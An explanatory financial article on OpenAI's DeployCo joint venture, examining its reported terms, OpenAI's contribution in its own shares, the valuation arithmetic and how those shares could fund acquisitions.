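# OpenAI's share-based contribution and super-voting control in the DeployCo joint venture

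## What DeployCo is and how its terms became known

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, is a joint venture that OpenAI launched on 11 May 2026 with a group of private equity firms, banks and consultancies. It charges other companies to send in engineers who build AI systems on OpenAI's models. OpenAI owns the majority of DeployCo and controls it. According to press reports, OpenAI contributed $500 million of its own equity, the outside investors contributed about $4 billion, and OpenAI holds a class of DeployCo shares with extra votes. The partners have not published their contracts, so much of what outsiders know about the deal comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

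### The business and its backers

DeployCo's clients mostly pay for the time of forward deployed engineers, software developers who work inside the client's organisation instead of delivering a finished program from outside. The American software company Palantir pioneered the model, as the Financial Times noted in *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* (2026). In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) described a typical job as beginning with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the client. The engineers and the client's managers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and install a system for each one, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, software tools and internal controls.

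OpenAI did this kind of work before DeployCo existed, and one early customer was the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's risk staff had spent months on an AI application for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. This account comes from 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July 2026. BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, so it is not a neutral source, but the example gives an idea of what the engineers do.

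Besides billing for engineers, DeployCo expects to take a share of the revenue from products it develops and deploys, and to co-own new products it creates, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's financial plans cited by Vinn and Hu in Reuters on 23 March 2026.

OpenAI's reason for starting such a business is that its models can already do far more than companies use them for. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, told sales staff in April that the biggest bottleneck was not the technology but "whether companies can deploy it", the Financial Times reported. Private equity firms raise money from pension funds and other large investors, buy established businesses, try to make them more profitable and sell them some years later. While they own these businesses, called portfolio companies, they have a strong say in what the companies spend on software. A few agreements with private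 equity firms could therefore bring OpenAI's tools into hundreds of companies quickly. OpenAI said its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

OpenAI also had financial motives. Engineers cost a great deal before they bring in revenue, and two people familiar with the talks told Vinn and Hu that a joint venture could absorb that expense while OpenAI prepared for a possible stock-market listing. It would also let OpenAI show investors the deployment business as a separate segment. OpenAI had reason to move quickly, because, as Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit told Vinn and Hu, a company finds it much harder to switch to a competitor once a customised model is built into its systems. OpenAI's rival Anthropic was courting private equity firms for a similar venture in the same weeks.

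At least two firms turned down both ventures, according to Vinn and Hu, including Thoma Bravo, one of the largest buyout firms in software. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, doubted the ventures' long-term profits and pointed out that many of his portfolio companies were already using AI tools. Other investors argued that a large private equity firm can deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic without investing, and that some of their peers were joining mainly because their own investors wanted to see an AI strategy. If access alone was not worth paying for, OpenAI had to offer more, which may explain the generous financial terms that became known in March.

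OpenAI's final count was 19 partners, of which it named 15. TPG, a large American private equity firm, leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as "co-lead founding partners". The other named founding partners are B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. Three consulting and integration firms, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey & Company, are also investors. Advent International's version of the same announcement, *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence* (2026), also lists Thrive as a founding partner. Neither company explained the difference, and three of the 19 remain unnamed.

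It is odd that consultancies are on the list, since DeployCo competes for some of the work they sell. Axios, in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*, suggested that the firms may get an early view of OpenAI's plans that they can pass on to clients, or that OpenAI may have persuaded them to help pay for a business that would replace them.

### From the first reports to the launch

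The first figures appeared on 16 March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced discussions with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital, and that the private equity investors would commit about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of roughly $10 billion. Reuters reported the same two figures and named Advent as another of the firms.

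A pre-money valuation is the value that the parties agree to put on a company before new investment. The post-money valuation adds the new money, which here gives $10 billion plus $4 billion, or about $14 billion. If every DeployCo share had cost the same, $4 billion would have bought 4/14 of the company, or about 29%, and the remaining 71% would have stayed with OpenAI and any other holders. Nobody has published the real percentages or explained whether the $10 billion already counts OpenAI's own contribution. The $10 billion was a negotiated figure and not a measure of trade, since DeployCo was still choosing its first clients more than four months later, as 赵 relayed.

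On 23 March, a week after the first reports, Vinn and Hu wrote that OpenAI had improved its offer and was now proposing preferred equity with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, along with early access to its newest models. Holders of preferred equity are paid before ordinary owners, so the outside investors, who would put in about $4 billion, would rank ahead of DeployCo's other partners. The reporters' sources said Anthropic's offer to private equity firms did not guarantee a minimum return.

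On 22 April, the Financial Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI would put in "an initial $500mn of its equity", which most naturally means shares in OpenAI itself. OpenAI would also have the option to add $1 billion later. The outside investors would commit their money for five years, and the 17.5% was an annual figure. OpenAI would own the majority of DeployCo and hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than other shares. Brad Lightcap, until recently OpenAI's chief operating officer, was managing the venture.

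The Financial Times also called DeployCo a "Delaware-listed LLC". No stock exchange is involved, so "listed" can only mean that the founders registered the company in Delaware. An LLC, or limited liability company, protects its owners from personal liability for its debts, as a corporation does, but leaves them largely free to write their own internal rules in a contract called the LLC agreement. That contract sets out who votes on what, who receives money first and who can remove the managers.

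The newspaper wrote that the round would value DeployCo at $10 billion, without specifying whether this was before or after the new money. The $4 billion would buy 29% of the company if the valuation was pre-money, but 40% if it was post-money. Bloomberg and Reuters had both specified pre-money in March, and Axios did so again in May, so 29% is the better guess.

Palyekar summarised the story for Reuters the same day, adding that the agency could not immediately verify it. On 4 May Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors, citing one person who asked for anonymity. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* relayed the Bloomberg report but described an option to invest up to $1.5 billion more. In the original report, $1.5 billion is the total of the first $500 million and the optional $1 billion.

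OpenAI made the venture public a week later, on 11 May, and announced that it had agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm whose roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists would join DeployCo. OpenAI's only statements about ownership and funding were that DeployCo is "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI" and that it would start with more than $4 billion of initial investment to expand its operations and acquire other firms.

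### Who vouches for each term

| Term | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI owns a majority and has control | OpenAI, on the record |
| More than $4 billion of initial investment | OpenAI, on the record |
| Pre-money valuation of about $10 billion | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg Law; also Vinn and Hu, recalling an earlier Reuters report, and Axios, citing nobody |
| Minimum return of 17.5% | Unnamed people, through Vinn and Hu and the Financial Times; also Axios, citing nobody |
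| $500 million of OpenAI's equity, with an option on $1 billion more | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
| Super-voting shares for OpenAI | One unnamed person, through the Financial Times |
| A cap on the outside investors' profits | Axios, citing nobody |

Of the unofficial terms, the return floor is the best supported, because two news organisations reported the same number a month apart, each from its own sources. Vinn and Hu had already reported the 17.5% figure for Reuters in March, so The Decoder's later listing of the floor among the details Reuters could not confirm is misleading. The super-voting shares are the least well supported of the main terms. Later articles repeated the claim from the Financial Times, which attributed it to a single "person with knowledge of the structure".

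There is some reason to believe that person. OpenAI's announcement confirmed several other details in the April report: the majority stake, the $4 billion, and all five investors the report named. The newspaper therefore probably had good sources for the rest. But OpenAI's use of the word "controlled" does not confirm that it has a special class of shares, because an owner with most of the ordinary votes already has control. The parties could also have changed a term in the 19 days between the report and the announcement. OpenAI, TPG, Bain, Advent, Brookfield and Goanna declined to comment to the Financial Times, which is not evidence either way.

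The initial $4 billion is the best-attested figure, but OpenAI did not specify who supplied it. Press reports say it came from outside investors, with OpenAI contributing a further $500 million. On an earnings call on 4 August, however, TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, told analysts that TPG had committed the money "together with OpenAI and a group of leading investment firms" (TPG, 2026). Taken literally, this includes OpenAI's contribution in the total, so the outside investors' share could be nearer $3.5 billion. He may have been speaking loosely. The March and April reports agree that about $4 billion was to come from outside investors, and that remains the more likely figure.

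### What has come out since the launch

Most of the later news concerns DeployCo's growth. By early July it was buying a second firm, Northslope, as Dina reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026), and the two purchases raised its number of engineers into the hundreds. On the August call Winkelried named a client, Conservice, which manages utility bills and belongs to one of TPG's funds. OpenAI had hoped its private equity partners would bring clients of this kind. DeployCo had begun automating how Conservice takes in bills and resolves unusual ones.

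An analyst on the same call asked directly about DeployCo, whose lead outside investor is TPG. Todd Sisitsky, TPG's president, replied that the firm was excited about the investment on its merits and about "the structure of the investment". He did not describe that structure, and none of the executives mentioned a guaranteed return, voting rights or OpenAI shares. Winkelried disclosed that TPG also holds direct stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has an interest in OpenAI's own value as well as the venture's.

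A stock-market listing by OpenAI would probably settle more questions about DeployCo's terms. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of its important contracts, and a venture with billions of dollars from outside investors would be hard to leave out. In March, Reuters still thought OpenAI might list within the year. By September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled that out, telling Fortune, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He gave the remaining work on safety and alignment as a reason. OpenAI need not publish a prospectus until it prepares to list. Delaware's public records also reveal little, because the founders of an LLC file only a short certificate with the state and keep the LLC agreement private.

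## What OpenAI contributes: its own shares instead of cash

OpenAI is probably paying for its part of DeployCo with OpenAI shares. The evidence is two sentences in the Financial Times report of 22 April 2026, and much of the later coverage omitted them or made them vaguer.

### What the Financial Times wrote

"Equity" can mean shares or the money an investor pays for them. A private equity firm that "puts in equity" to buy a company is paying cash. A report that OpenAI will invest $500 million of equity could therefore describe a cash payment.

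The Financial Times was more specific, writing that OpenAI would put in $500 million "of its equity", which means stock that OpenAI issues. The article later mentions "the OpenAI equity held by the joint venture", which DeployCo could use to acquire technology and intellectual property. If OpenAI had paid only in cash, DeployCo would have no OpenAI equity to spend. The phrase also can't refer to OpenAI's stake in DeployCo, because OpenAI holds that stake itself.

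In her Reuters summary the same day, Palyekar wrote that OpenAI would invest "$500 million of equity", omitting the word "its" and the sentence about acquisitions. Quartz (2026) wrote that DeployCo would receive a "$500 million equity stake from OpenAI", which could mean shares but does not specify whose. The most misleading change is in The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*, since most readers would take a company's "own capital" to mean cash. The Next Web used the phrase again in May in *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). Neither article gives a source for a cash payment, and the earlier one credits the Financial Times for the figures, so the new wording is not evidence against a contribution in shares.

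The original report does not specify the class of shares, or whether DeployCo receives them at once or only gets a right to them later. It was published before the deal closed, and its headline described OpenAI as "in talks" while its first sentence said OpenAI was already pledging the money. OpenAI did not mention a contribution of its own when it announced the venture. It may have described one in the draft prospectus it sent to the US securities regulator in June, but it filed that document confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

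### How a company pays with its own shares

OpenAI's board can issue new shares for the contribution, or the company can use shares it has bought back. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of its shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Those shares came too late for a contribution made at the May launch, but OpenAI could use them for a later one.

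OpenAI and the outside investors then have to agree on what each OpenAI share is worth. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the natural reference is the price from its latest funding round. Once they agree, OpenAI transfers the shares to DeployCo, which records them as an asset and issues its own shares to OpenAI in return. The outside investors pay in cash, which DeployCo needs for salaries and other bills that it cannot easily pay in OpenAI shares.

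OpenAI spends no cash in this exchange. If it issues new shares, it dilutes its existing owners, who each then hold a slightly smaller fraction of the company. The largest owners include Microsoft, which held about 27% at the end of March according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's equity was worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

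A smaller fraction is not necessarily a loss. Suppose OpenAI has N shares worth p each, and it issues n new ones in exchange for DeployCo shares worth A. Each OpenAI share is then worth

(N × p + A) / (N + n),

which equals p exactly when A = n × p. The old owners lose only if the DeployCo shares are worth less than the OpenAI shares given for them, and they gain if the DeployCo shares are worth more. Microsoft has already had the pleasant version of this. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 reduced Microsoft's percentage, yet Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI over nine months, which om.co attributes mainly to that dilution.

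OpenAI also transfers less than $500 million in value to outsiders at the start, because it owns most of the company that receives the shares. If OpenAI held 71% of DeployCo, the figure that equal pricing would give, it would keep an indirect claim on about $355 million of the shares, and the outside investors would have a claim on the other $145 million or so. This split is rough because holders of preferred equity rank ahead of ordinary owners, and it lasts only until DeployCo spends the shares.

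### What the shares are worth

The reference price for OpenAI's shares in spring 2026 came from a funding round. In February, OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion of committed capital and a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

At that valuation the first contribution is tiny:

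$500 million / $852 billion = 0.059% of OpenAI.

The optional $1 billion would bring the total to $1.5 billion, or 0.18% of OpenAI. An owner with a 27% stake would drop to about 26.98% after the first contribution and 26.95% after both.

Vested Finance, a platform that sells investments in private companies, lists a price of $687.69 a share for the March round. Dividing $852 billion by that price gives about 1.24 billion OpenAI shares, and $500 million would equal roughly 727,000 of them. Both share counts are estimates based on a vendor's listing, and nobody has reported the price that OpenAI and its partners used for DeployCo.

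In November OpenAI raised $11 billion in a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Multiplying the $500 million by 1,250/852 gives $734 million. But a company's valuation can also rise because new investors put in money in exchange for new shares, which does not raise the value of existing shares. Reuters did not specify whether the $1.25 trillion included the new money. If it did, the $11 billion must be subtracted before comparing the valuation with March's.

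How much to subtract is also uncertain because the round was not finished. Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more.

The March valuation of $852 billion counts $35 billion from Amazon as if it had already been paid. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in that round, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If the November valuation covered only shares that investors had paid for, it was divided among about 4% fewer shares, and each was worth about 4% more.

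| What the $1.25 trillion covers | Value of the first $500 million of shares |
|---|---|
| No new money | $734 million |
| The $11 billion already raised | $727 million |
| $20 billion, if the round reaches that size | $722 million |
| The $11 billion already raised, but not Amazon's conditional shares | $758 million |

Smaller changes in the number of shares have less effect on the block's value. If OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought from employees in August, the count fell by about 0.8%, which would add about $6 million. Each 1% increase in the count from new shares for staff or acquisitions would subtract about $7 million. OpenAI has not published the figures. A reasonable estimate of the block's value is about $730 million, up about 45% since spring, if DeployCo received the whole block at the March price and still holds it.

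This is a gain on paper. In *OpenAI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) called private valuations "administered prices" because nobody has to find buyers for the whole company at the stated figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had originally sought a $1.5 trillion valuation in the November round, at which the block would have been worth about $880 million. But the August purchase from employees still used $852 billion, so at these valuations the block gained nothing in its first three months.

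The value of DeployCo's OpenAI shares also depends on their class. Investors in private funding rounds usually receive preferred shares, and a headline valuation applies the price of those shares to every share in the company. If DeployCo received ordinary shares at the preferred price, they were worth somewhat less than $500 million from the start.

### The option to add $1 billion

OpenAI has the option to add a further $1 billion later, according to the Financial Times, and nothing in the report suggests that the outside investors can demand it. Only the first $500 million is therefore a firm commitment, and headlines about OpenAI committing $1.5 billion include the optional amount. The Decoder misreported the size of the option, which would put the maximum at $2 billion instead of the correct $1.5 billion.

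The report does not say whether OpenAI would pay the extra $1 billion in shares, though the context suggests it would. If so, the cost depends on whether the contract fixes a dollar amount or a number of shares, which nobody has reported. For a fixed number of shares, the table assumes the number that $1 billion would have bought at the March price, and it ignores other changes in OpenAI's share count.

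| OpenAI's valuation when it uses the option | If the contract fixes $1 billion | If the contract fixes 1.45 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $426 billion (half the March figure) | 2.91 million shares | worth $0.5 billion |
| $852 billion | 1.45 million shares | worth $1 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 0.99 million shares | worth $1.47 billion |

If OpenAI contributes a fixed dollar amount in shares, DeployCo knows what value it will receive, but OpenAI's existing owners face more dilution if the share price falls and less if it rises. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $1 billion in shares amounts to 0.08% of the company, compared with 0.12% in spring. If OpenAI instead contributes a fixed number of shares, its owners know how much dilution to expect, and the value DeployCo receives changes with the share price.

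What OpenAI gets in return may matter more than either. If DeployCo doubles in value and OpenAI can still buy in at the launch price, its $1 billion would buy shares worth close to $2 billion, at the expense of the other owners. If OpenAI has to pay the going price, the option is little more than permission to invest. The price of the DeployCo shares and any expiry date are also unreported, so the option can't be valued.

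### Where the rest of the $10 billion comes from

OpenAI's $500 million is only 5% of the roughly $10 billion pre-money valuation that Bloomberg Law reported. Adding the optional $1 billion would still leave $8.5 billion unexplained. The gap is smaller if the $10 billion was a post-money figure, as the Financial Times' wording allows. Subtracting the $4 billion of new money and the $500 million of OpenAI shares then leaves $5.5 billion, which is still far more than OpenAI is known to have put in.

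OpenAI's majority stake is also hard to explain by its reported contribution. If the partners had divided DeployCo according to what each paid in, OpenAI's $500 million beside the others' $4 billion would have bought it about 11%. To own more than half on equal terms, OpenAI would have needed credit for more than $4 billion, including at least $3.5 billion for something other than the reported shares. Alternatively, the outside investors may have accepted a smaller stake than their money would normally buy because the return floor compensated them.

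Access to OpenAI's models is the most obvious candidate. OpenAI described DeployCo as "an extension of OpenAI", whose engineers stay close to its research and product teams and can design systems around future capabilities. Any consultancy can pay to use OpenAI's models, so the value depends on what DeployCo gets beyond that. A long, exclusive licence at a low price could be worth billions, while an arrangement that OpenAI can end at will, with DeployCo paying the normal price for every use, would be worth much less. OpenAI has not said which is closer to the actual terms, or whether a licence exists.

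Staff can account for only a small part of the $9.5 billion. The Financial Times reported that Lightcap had overseen the hiring of dozens of engineers by April, and OpenAI is lending DeployCo some of its own. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, spent four years at OpenAI leading a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers, according to 赵. This experience is valuable in a new field, but $9.5 billion spread over even 500 engineers comes to $19 million each, and the engineers on loan can return to OpenAI. Nobody has disclosed who pays their salaries during the loan.

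The consulting firms that DeployCo is buying do not explain the gap either. If DeployCo uses the outside investors' cash to buy a firm at a fair price, it exchanges one asset for another of equal value, which cannot account for a valuation set before the cash arrived.

That leaves OpenAI's name and the business it might bring in. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products, and those that want help with them may well prefer engineers with direct access to OpenAI. Investors in young companies routinely pay for expected revenue, but this forecast is demanding. DeployCo would have to grow in value from $10 billion to about $22 billion in five years to match the 17.5% a year promised to the outside investors. Some of the expected revenue would also come from companies that the private equity firms own, so the firms accepted a higher price partly because of customers they were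 bringing to DeployCo themselves.

The investors may not have cared much about the valuation. In an ordinary funding round, investors have reason to argue for a lower valuation because the same money then buys a larger part of the company and its future profits. DeployCo's outside investors reportedly have a guaranteed minimum return, and Axios reported that their profits are also capped. The percentage they own may still matter between those two limits, but it matters little outside them. OpenAI could have secured the $10 billion valuation by offering a generous guaranteed minimum in exchange. This is an inference from the reported terms, but it would help explain how a company that had barely started could be valued so highly. If it is right, the $10 billion is a poor guide to what an ordinary DeployCo share would sell for without a guarantee.

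The partners have not published an independent appraisal or a breakdown of the $10 billion, and have not said whether the figure includes the OpenAI shares.

### Shares compared with cash

The usual argument for paying in shares is that OpenAI needs its cash for computing. According to Rolfes, it expected to use up about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. Deutscher, citing a July count by The Information, puts its commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion.

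But the amount saved is small. OpenAI uses up $27 billion a year, so $500 million lasts it about a week. It could also have paid DeployCo in cash. At the end of March it had just closed the $122 billion round, and it reported an untouched credit line of about $4.7 billion. The purchase of employees' shares is even stronger evidence against a shortage of cash, because OpenAI spent about 14 times its initial contribution on it three months after DeployCo's launch.

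Contributing shares may turn out to cost OpenAI more than contributing cash. OpenAI shares worth $500 million in spring were worth about $730 million in November. If OpenAI had paid in cash, its existing owners would have kept that gain of roughly $230 million.

This comparison slightly overstates the cost of paying in shares, because OpenAI gets much of its cash by selling shares. If it had paid DeployCo $500 million in cash in May and immediately sold $500 million of new shares at the March valuation to replace it, its owners would have been diluted by the same amount. Cash would have been cheaper only if OpenAI could wait before replacing it, or borrow instead. If it had waited until November, it could have raised the $500 million by selling about 0.04% of itself instead of 0.059%. But nobody could be sure in May that the share price would rise, and if it had fallen, paying in shares would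 have looked like the better choice. Weeks later the price looked doubtful. In June, according to Rolfes, OpenAI's advisers reportedly gave it a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027. Rolfes concluded that demand for the shares was weaker than OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI's owners also keep part of any gain in the shares' value while DeployCo holds them, because OpenAI is DeployCo's majority owner. A cap on the outside investors' profits could increase that part. Once DeployCo uses the shares to buy a company, later gains go to the company's sellers.

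TPG and Goanna had reason to accept the shares easily. OpenAI announced that TPG had co-led its March round and Goanna had taken part, so both had agreed to the $852 billion valuation only weeks before DeployCo's launch and had little basis for calling it too high. Using shares saved OpenAI some cash, but not much. The better reason to use them is probably that DeployCo can offer them to the owners of companies and technology it wants to buy, as the Financial Times' sources hinted.

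## How DeployCo can buy companies and technology with OpenAI shares

The Financial Times said DeployCo could buy "technology and intellectual property" with OpenAI shares, but did not attribute this to anyone in particular. Taken literally, the phrase covers software, patents and the firms that own them. The two firms DeployCo has taken on so far are consultancies, whose main asset is their staff, but nothing in the reported terms would prevent DeployCo from buying a consultancy with OpenAI shares too.

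### The steps of a purchase

DeployCo and the owners of a company it wants to buy would normally agree on a price in dollars, then decide how much DeployCo pays in cash and how much in OpenAI shares. The owners don't all have to receive the same mix. Buyers often pay small shareholders entirely in cash, partly because US securities law can require extra disclosure when people who are neither wealthy nor professional investors receive unlisted shares.

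The two sides need a price per OpenAI share to convert the dollar amount into a number of shares. DeployCo would probably propose the price from OpenAI's latest funding round. The sellers would argue for a lower price, because it would get them more shares. In May, they could have cited The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*, which reported that investors were discussing sales of existing OpenAI shares at prices below the $852 billion valuation.

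Months can pass between signing and closing, because competition authorities and other regulators may have to approve the purchase. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies of most purchases above roughly $130 million and then usually wait 30 days. OpenAI hired the law firm Slaughter and May to advise on British competition law and foreign-investment rules for the purchase of London-based Tomoro. OpenAI presumably also has to agree to any large purchase, as the controlling owner.

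At closing, DeployCo pays the cash and transfers the shares, and OpenAI records the sellers as shareholders. OpenAI issues no new shares at this point, so the purchase does not dilute its existing shareholders. Any dilution happened when DeployCo first received the shares.

DeployCo can buy a piece of technology without buying the rest of the company that owns it. The company then signs over its patents or the copyright in its code and receives the OpenAI shares itself. Its owners get the shares only if the company passes them on.

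A consultancy is worth little to DeployCo if its engineers leave after the sale, so buyers usually make part of the payment conditional on key people staying. For example, the founders might receive some of their shares in yearly instalments (vesting) and lose the rest if they resign early. Shares work well for this because they can rise in value before they vest, which gives the founders another reason to stay.

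### An invented example

Suppose DeployCo buys an engineering firm for $200 million, paying $50 million in cash and $150 million in OpenAI shares. At the March price of $687.69 a share, the sellers would receive about 218,000 shares, or 30% of DeployCo's estimated initial holding.

Suppose also that $60 million of the shares go to the founders in three equal yearly instalments, as long as they stay. If they leave after one year, they lose shares that were worth $40 million at the agreed price.

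| Change in OpenAI's share price after the agreement | Value of all the shares | Sellers' total, with cash | Sellers' total if the founders leave after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $200 million | $160 million |
| Rises 40% | $210 million | $260 million | $204 million |
| Falls 40% | $90 million | $140 million | $116 million |

Shares make up three quarters of the price, so a 40% change in their value changes the sellers' total by 30%. A larger share of cash would reduce both the sellers' risk and their possible gain.

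The table assumes the contract fixes the number of shares. If it instead fixes their dollar value at closing, DeployCo bears the risk of price changes until then. After a 40% fall, it would have to hand over about 364,000 shares, or half of its original holding, to provide $150 million. After a 40% rise, about 156,000 would be enough. The parties can also divide the risk with a "collar", which keeps the dollar value fixed only while the share price stays within an agreed range. Once the sellers own the shares, they bear the risk of any further price changes unless DeployCo has promised to compensate them.

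### Why a seller might accept or refuse the shares

The main attraction for sellers is the chance of a large gain. With the estimated 45% rise since March, the $150 million of shares in the example would have been worth almost $220 million by November. The owners of a small consultancy would otherwise find it hard to buy that many OpenAI shares.

But the sellers can't easily sell unlisted shares, and a private buyer who knows this will usually expect a discount. If the sellers in the example think each share is worth 20% less to them than the agreed price, they value the $150 million of shares at $120 million. They would need $187.5 million of shares to feel they had received the full $200 million. DeployCo would do better to pay such sellers in cash, because shares are a cheap way to pay only when the sellers value them at least as highly as DeployCo does.

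US securities law adds a waiting period. Shares that a company sells privately are "restricted securities", which holders usually resell to the public under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 144. An ordinary holder must wait one year, or six months if the company has been filing public reports for at least 90 days. The wait starts again when someone obtains the shares from an affiliate of the company that issued them. DeployCo is an affiliate of OpenAI because OpenAI controls it, so the sellers of a firm that DeployCo bought with OpenAI shares would have to wait even if DeployCo had already held the shares for two years.

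They can look for a private buyer sooner, but private companies usually restrict such sales by contract. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise transfers of its shares made without its written consent. OpenAI sometimes buys shares back from its staff, as it did in August. Whether founders who join DeployCo when it buys their company qualify for the next buyback will depend on the terms of that offer.

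A stock-market listing would remove most of these obstacles, though not at once. Banks that manage a listing typically require existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for about 180 days. If OpenAI listed on 1 April 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, the sellers could not sell until 28 September, when the share price might be well below the listing price.

The listing date is uncertain. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Because investors showed less interest than it expected, OpenAI had also lowered the targets for its current funding round, from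 $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation is still far above March's $852 billion, but the cut shows the risk of accepting the shares at the newest price.

Until OpenAI goes public, sellers also have little public information for checking that price. They can ask to see OpenAI's accounts under a confidentiality agreement, and someone selling a $200 million firm would have the bargaining power to insist. The owners of a small consultancy might have to rely on funding rounds and press reports. According to Dina, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August and OpenAI's losses were widening.

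Founders who stay on take a further risk, since their jobs and much of their wealth would both depend on OpenAI. If OpenAI did badly, DeployCo would probably lose work as the shares lost value. A founder whose savings are mostly in the company being sold might reasonably prefer a lower price in cash.

### Tomoro and Northslope

Tomoro, founded in 2023, builds AI systems for companies such as Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell. Its office will become DeployCo's European hub, according to The Next Web. The May announcement suggests that OpenAI itself was the buyer of the firm and its roughly 150 specialists. In it, the company wrote that "OpenAI has agreed to acquire Tomoro" and that the team would become part of DeployCo after closing.

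Lawyers on both sides used similar language. Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* says the firm advised OpenAI on "its agreement to acquire Tomoro". Travers Smith, which represented Tomoro, called the deal an "acquisition by OpenAI", though it also called Tomoro the founding acquisition for DeployCo. This is good evidence that OpenAI or another of its subsidiaries signed the contract, but not proof, because announcements often name the parent company when a subsidiary is the formal buyer.

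It matters who bought Tomoro because OpenAI would not have needed the OpenAI shares that DeployCo holds. It could have paid Tomoro's owners in cash or newly issued OpenAI shares and then transferred the firm to DeployCo, either as part of its contribution or in return for payment.

Neither side has disclosed the price or the form of payment. Travers Smith advised on Tomoro's share option schemes, so some staff probably had rights to buy Tomoro shares. A buyer has to pay out such options, cancel them or replace them with options in another company. All three are possible in a cash purchase, so the legal work doesn't show whether the staff received OpenAI shares.

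OpenAI expected the purchase to close "in the coming months", and The Next Web reported that it would close in the second half of 2026. It has probably closed since. Slaughter and May wrote in an undated notice that the acquisition "brought" the specialists into DeployCo, and in late July 赵 also described them as having joined.

The buyer is clearer in the Northslope deal. OpenAI told Axios in July that DeployCo itself had agreed to acquire the firm, whose founders came from Palantir (*OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). 赵 named OpenAI as the buyer, apparently as shorthand. The deal still needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced it.

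If DeployCo bought Northslope, it could have paid with its OpenAI shares or with cash from its initial funding, which was partly meant for acquisitions. OpenAI did not disclose the terms. Northslope's size is also unclear. According to Dina, Northslope alone had hundreds of engineers, but Axios reported that DeployCo had "hundreds" in total after the purchase.

DeployCo does not appear to have announced another purchase by early December, and there is no public evidence that it has spent any of its OpenAI shares. OpenAI continued to buy technology companies in its own name. In June it agreed to acquire Ona, a start-up whose software lets AI agents work for long periods in the cloud (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire Ona to expand Codex for persistent agent work*). In November it announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. Both purchases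 were meant to improve Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and are the kind of technology deal that the Financial Times had in mind for DeployCo.

### What the shares add to OpenAI's own buying power

OpenAI could already pay for companies in shares without a joint venture, and it did so at least three times in 2025, according to press reports. In May it announced the purchase of io Products, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned part of io, so it paid about $5 billion in shares for the rest. In September it agreed to buy Statsig, which makes software for testing new product features, for $1.1 billion in shares. It also bought Neptune.ai, whose software tracks the training of AI models, for a reported sum of less than $400 million in shares. The deal database Mergr dates that purchase to 3 December in its entry *OpenAI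 Acquires Neptune.ai*.

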